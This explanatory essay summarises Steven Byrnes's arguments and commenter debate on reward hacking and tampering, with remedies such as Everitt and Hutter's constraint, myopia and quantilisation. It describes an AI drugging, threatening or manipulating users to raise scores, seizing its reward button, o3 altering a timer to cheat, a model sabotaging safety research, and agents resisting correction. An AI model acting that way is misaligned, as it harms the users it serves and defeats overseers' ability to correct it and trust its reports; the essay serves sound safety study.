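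Engineers often stop training early to keep a model from fitting the noise in its data. This works when the true pattern is simple enough for the model to learn it before the noise. Byrnes doubts that an agent will likewise learn the right desires first. "Don't mislead people" is no simpler than "don't get caught misleading people", since following either requires an agent to model what other people believe. He expects the agent to learn the bad version first, because people get annoyed as soon as they catch it. There may then be no good time to stop training. A commenter pointed out that the terms *under-sculpting* and *over-sculpting* wrongly suggest a good middle point, since an agent can have both problems at once.

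Stopping the updates creates another problem when the agent meets something new. Suppose designers make an AGI value "human flourishing" and then freeze its desires. It considers talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith, which fits some associations of flourishing and conflicts with others. A person would think about the case from several sides and notice how they felt about it. Byrnes argues that the concept seems clearer to people than it is, because when they ask whether something is flourishing, they are partly asking whether it seems good to them. An AGI without human social instincts would have only the associations. It might form a preference almost at random, or replace the old concept with new ones that it didn't care about.

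Byrnes expects such failures to be blatant, but concedes he has no crisp argument for this. A commenter replied that language models already reason well about unusual moral cases and that much of human morality comes from culture. He noted that instinct alone had left most people before the 18th century untroubled by slavery. Byrnes attributed the models' good behaviour to imitation of human text, which he doesn't expect to play the same role in a brain-like AGI. He also said he might have been thinking about the problem of new cases in slightly the wrong way.

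### A reward function that adapts to its user

Byrnes argues that Silver and Sutton's adjustable combination of measurements would reward the wrong things. If a user wanted to get fitter, the AI could raise the step count by forcing the user to exercise without end, or by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. It could improve the sleep score by drugging the user. If the user's satisfaction also counted toward the reward, the AI could threaten or manipulate the user into reporting it.

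He compares adjusting the combination to moving around in a "100-dimensional snake pit", where every available reward function is dangerous. A small calculation shows when this is right. Suppose honest coaching scores 6 out of 10 for steps and 7 for reported satisfaction, while the paint shaker and a threat score 10 for each. For any positive weights $w_1$ and $w_2$,

$$10w_1 + 10w_2 > 6w_1 + 7w_2$$

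so changing the weights can't make honest coaching the better option. A measurement that the AI was unable to fake would help, if it received enough weight and reflected what the user wanted.

Several commenters defended parts of the proposal or thought that Byrnes had identified the wrong fault. One argued that an AI would be too weak to force anyone to praise it while its values were forming, and that trying would bring negative feedback. This commenter saw a greater danger that the AI would learn some odd stand-in for reward that later generalised badly. Byrnes answered that a good learner doesn't get stuck on its early lessons. AlphaZero, a later relative of AlphaGo that also plays chess, learned that losing the queen is usually bad and still discovered when to sacrifice it. People likewise invented ice cream and video games, which trigger their innate rewards strongly even though nothing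 like them existed 100,000 years ago.

Another commenter thought that reward hacking would also make AIs less capable, so companies would have to solve it before they could build anything very powerful. Byrnes suggested that companies could avoid this by giving an AI a project, such as earning a billion dollars, and pressing its reward button only after checking that the money was there. This would work until the AI became able to seize the button. The method would be much less useful for AI safety research, because experts in that field often disagree about whether an argument is sound, and the AI would learn to convince them instead of being right. The commenter was more optimistic about checking such research, since verifying a solution is often easier than finding one.

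### Do language models pursue their graders?

Language models trained by reinforcement learning sometimes exploit the programs that score them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks. When asked to make a program run faster, it once altered the timer instead. When METR asked about this kind of behaviour, o3 answered that users did not want it. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers described a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and then misbehaved in other ways, including attempts to sabotage research on AI safety. When the researchers stated in the training instructions that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. These results don't establish that the models value a high score for its own sake,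 because a learned habit of exploiting tests would look much the same. The effect of the instructions suggests that what a model learns from its rewards depends on how it interprets the task.

A language model also acquires its behaviour differently from a TD-trained, brain-like agent. It first learns to predict human text, and Byrnes stresses that this training turns observations directly into behaviour. A model that has learned that the next letter is "a" will write "a", whereas a person who predicts someone else's next movement doesn't automatically make it. Reinforcement learning comes later, often without a critic, and adjusts habits that the model has mostly taken from people. The model's weights usually stop changing before anyone uses it. Byrnes's agent would start with no useful desires, then form and revise them throughout its life.

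Imitating people probably gives a language model some decent habits that a brain-like agent would lack. But a language model has read about graders, tests and rewards before it receives its first reward, whereas a child enjoys candy long before she hears of neural signals. "Finders keepers" should therefore protect a language model less against valuing the score.

### Proposed remedies

Everitt and Hutter wanted an agent that learns from rewards what to value but has no reason to forge them. Their agent keeps a probability $C(u)$ for each utility function its designers might have in mind and updates these probabilities when rewards arrive. This alone doesn't remove the reason to forge rewards, because if the chess program sets its sensor to report 1, it will take the 1 as evidence that its designers approve of the current position. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without a further constraint,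 such an agent gives every action exactly the same value as an ordinary reward maximiser does.

They therefore allow only actions for which two predictions agree in every state $s$ that might result:

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s) \quad \text{for every reward } r$$

The left side is the probability that the sensor will report $r$. The right side is the probability that $r$ is what the designers would really give for that state. Suppose the program thinks there is a 50% chance that a position counts as a win. With an honest sensor, it also predicts a report of 1 with a probability of 50%. With a rigged sensor, it predicts a report of 1 with certainty, so the two sides disagree and it may not rig the sensor. Under this constraint the reward drops out of the agent's calculation, and it chooses by its current beliefs about utility:

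$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

The designers don't have to list the forbidden kinds of tampering. But they need a reliable way to build a $C$ that agrees with $B$ whenever the sensor is accurate, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do this. Their proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It also assumes that the person giving the reward judges the state correctly, so it doesn't protect against an agent that fools that person.

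In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter propose *current-RF optimisation*, in which the agent scores predicted futures with the reward function it has now. The agent gains nothing by replacing that function with one that always returns the maximum, for the same reason that an observation-utility agent doesn't want to rig its box. It might still feed the function false information. It might also resist designers who wanted to correct the function, since a corrected version would lead to futures that the current one scores badly.

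Other remedies limit the agent's planning. An agent that cares only about reward in the next hour has little reason to spend years taking control of its reward. Cohen and colleagues discuss this approach, known as *myopia*, and Byrnes objects that it gives up the long-term planning that makes such agents valuable. Cohen and colleagues also discuss *quantilisation*, in which the agent chooses at random from, say, the best 1% of the actions a person might take. Any one action is then at most 100 times as likely as it would be for the person. If a person would tamper with the reward one time in a million, the agent would do so at most one time in 10,000. The risk grows with the number of decisions, and the agent is mostly limited to actions a person might try.

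Designers of a brain-like AGI could instead directly change how much it values particular concepts. If they could find the concept of reward in its world-model, they could hold that concept's value at neutral. They could also raise the weight on human flourishing, as Herd imagined, and prevent later rewards from lowering it. Byrnes has proposed a plan of this kind but has become more pessimistic about it, because a concept's meaning can change even when its value is frozen. Jeremy Gillen and others hope to find concepts precise enough to keep their meaning in any future. Byrnes doesn't know of any that would also be safe for a powerful AGI to pursue and useful enough to protect people from other AIs.

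He now puts more hope in reward functions that respond to what the agent is thinking as well as to what it does. He imagines an all-powerful being who offers to give his spouse a bubble tea if he presses a button that destroys a planet of peaceful aliens. He would never meet the aliens and nobody would ever know, but he refuses because the thought of their suffering is unpleasant. An AGI whose reward depended only on its visible behaviour would get no negative reward for a harm that nobody discovered.

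This raises the question of why people don't gradually learn that they suffer nothing when they harm someone far away. Byrnes suggests that a learned detector in the brain recognises thoughts about other people and triggers social reactions. It learns only when the senses show that a person is present, but it keeps working at other times. People can then feel compassion for someone who is absent, and experience doesn't wear that compassion away. The same kind of arrangement could also preserve mistakes. Someone whose fear of spiders keeps confirming itself may stay afraid of harmless ones after thousands of encounters.

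A commenter doubted that compassion restrains people as much as Byrnes supposed, and guessed that at least 1 to 5% of people would keep pressing the button. He thought that dependence on others and fear of punishment explain more of people's good behaviour, and that neither would restrain an AGI powerful enough to do without people. Byrnes largely agreed, because he uses human kindness only as evidence that a suitable reward function can exist. He says that nobody, including him, knows how to write one yet.
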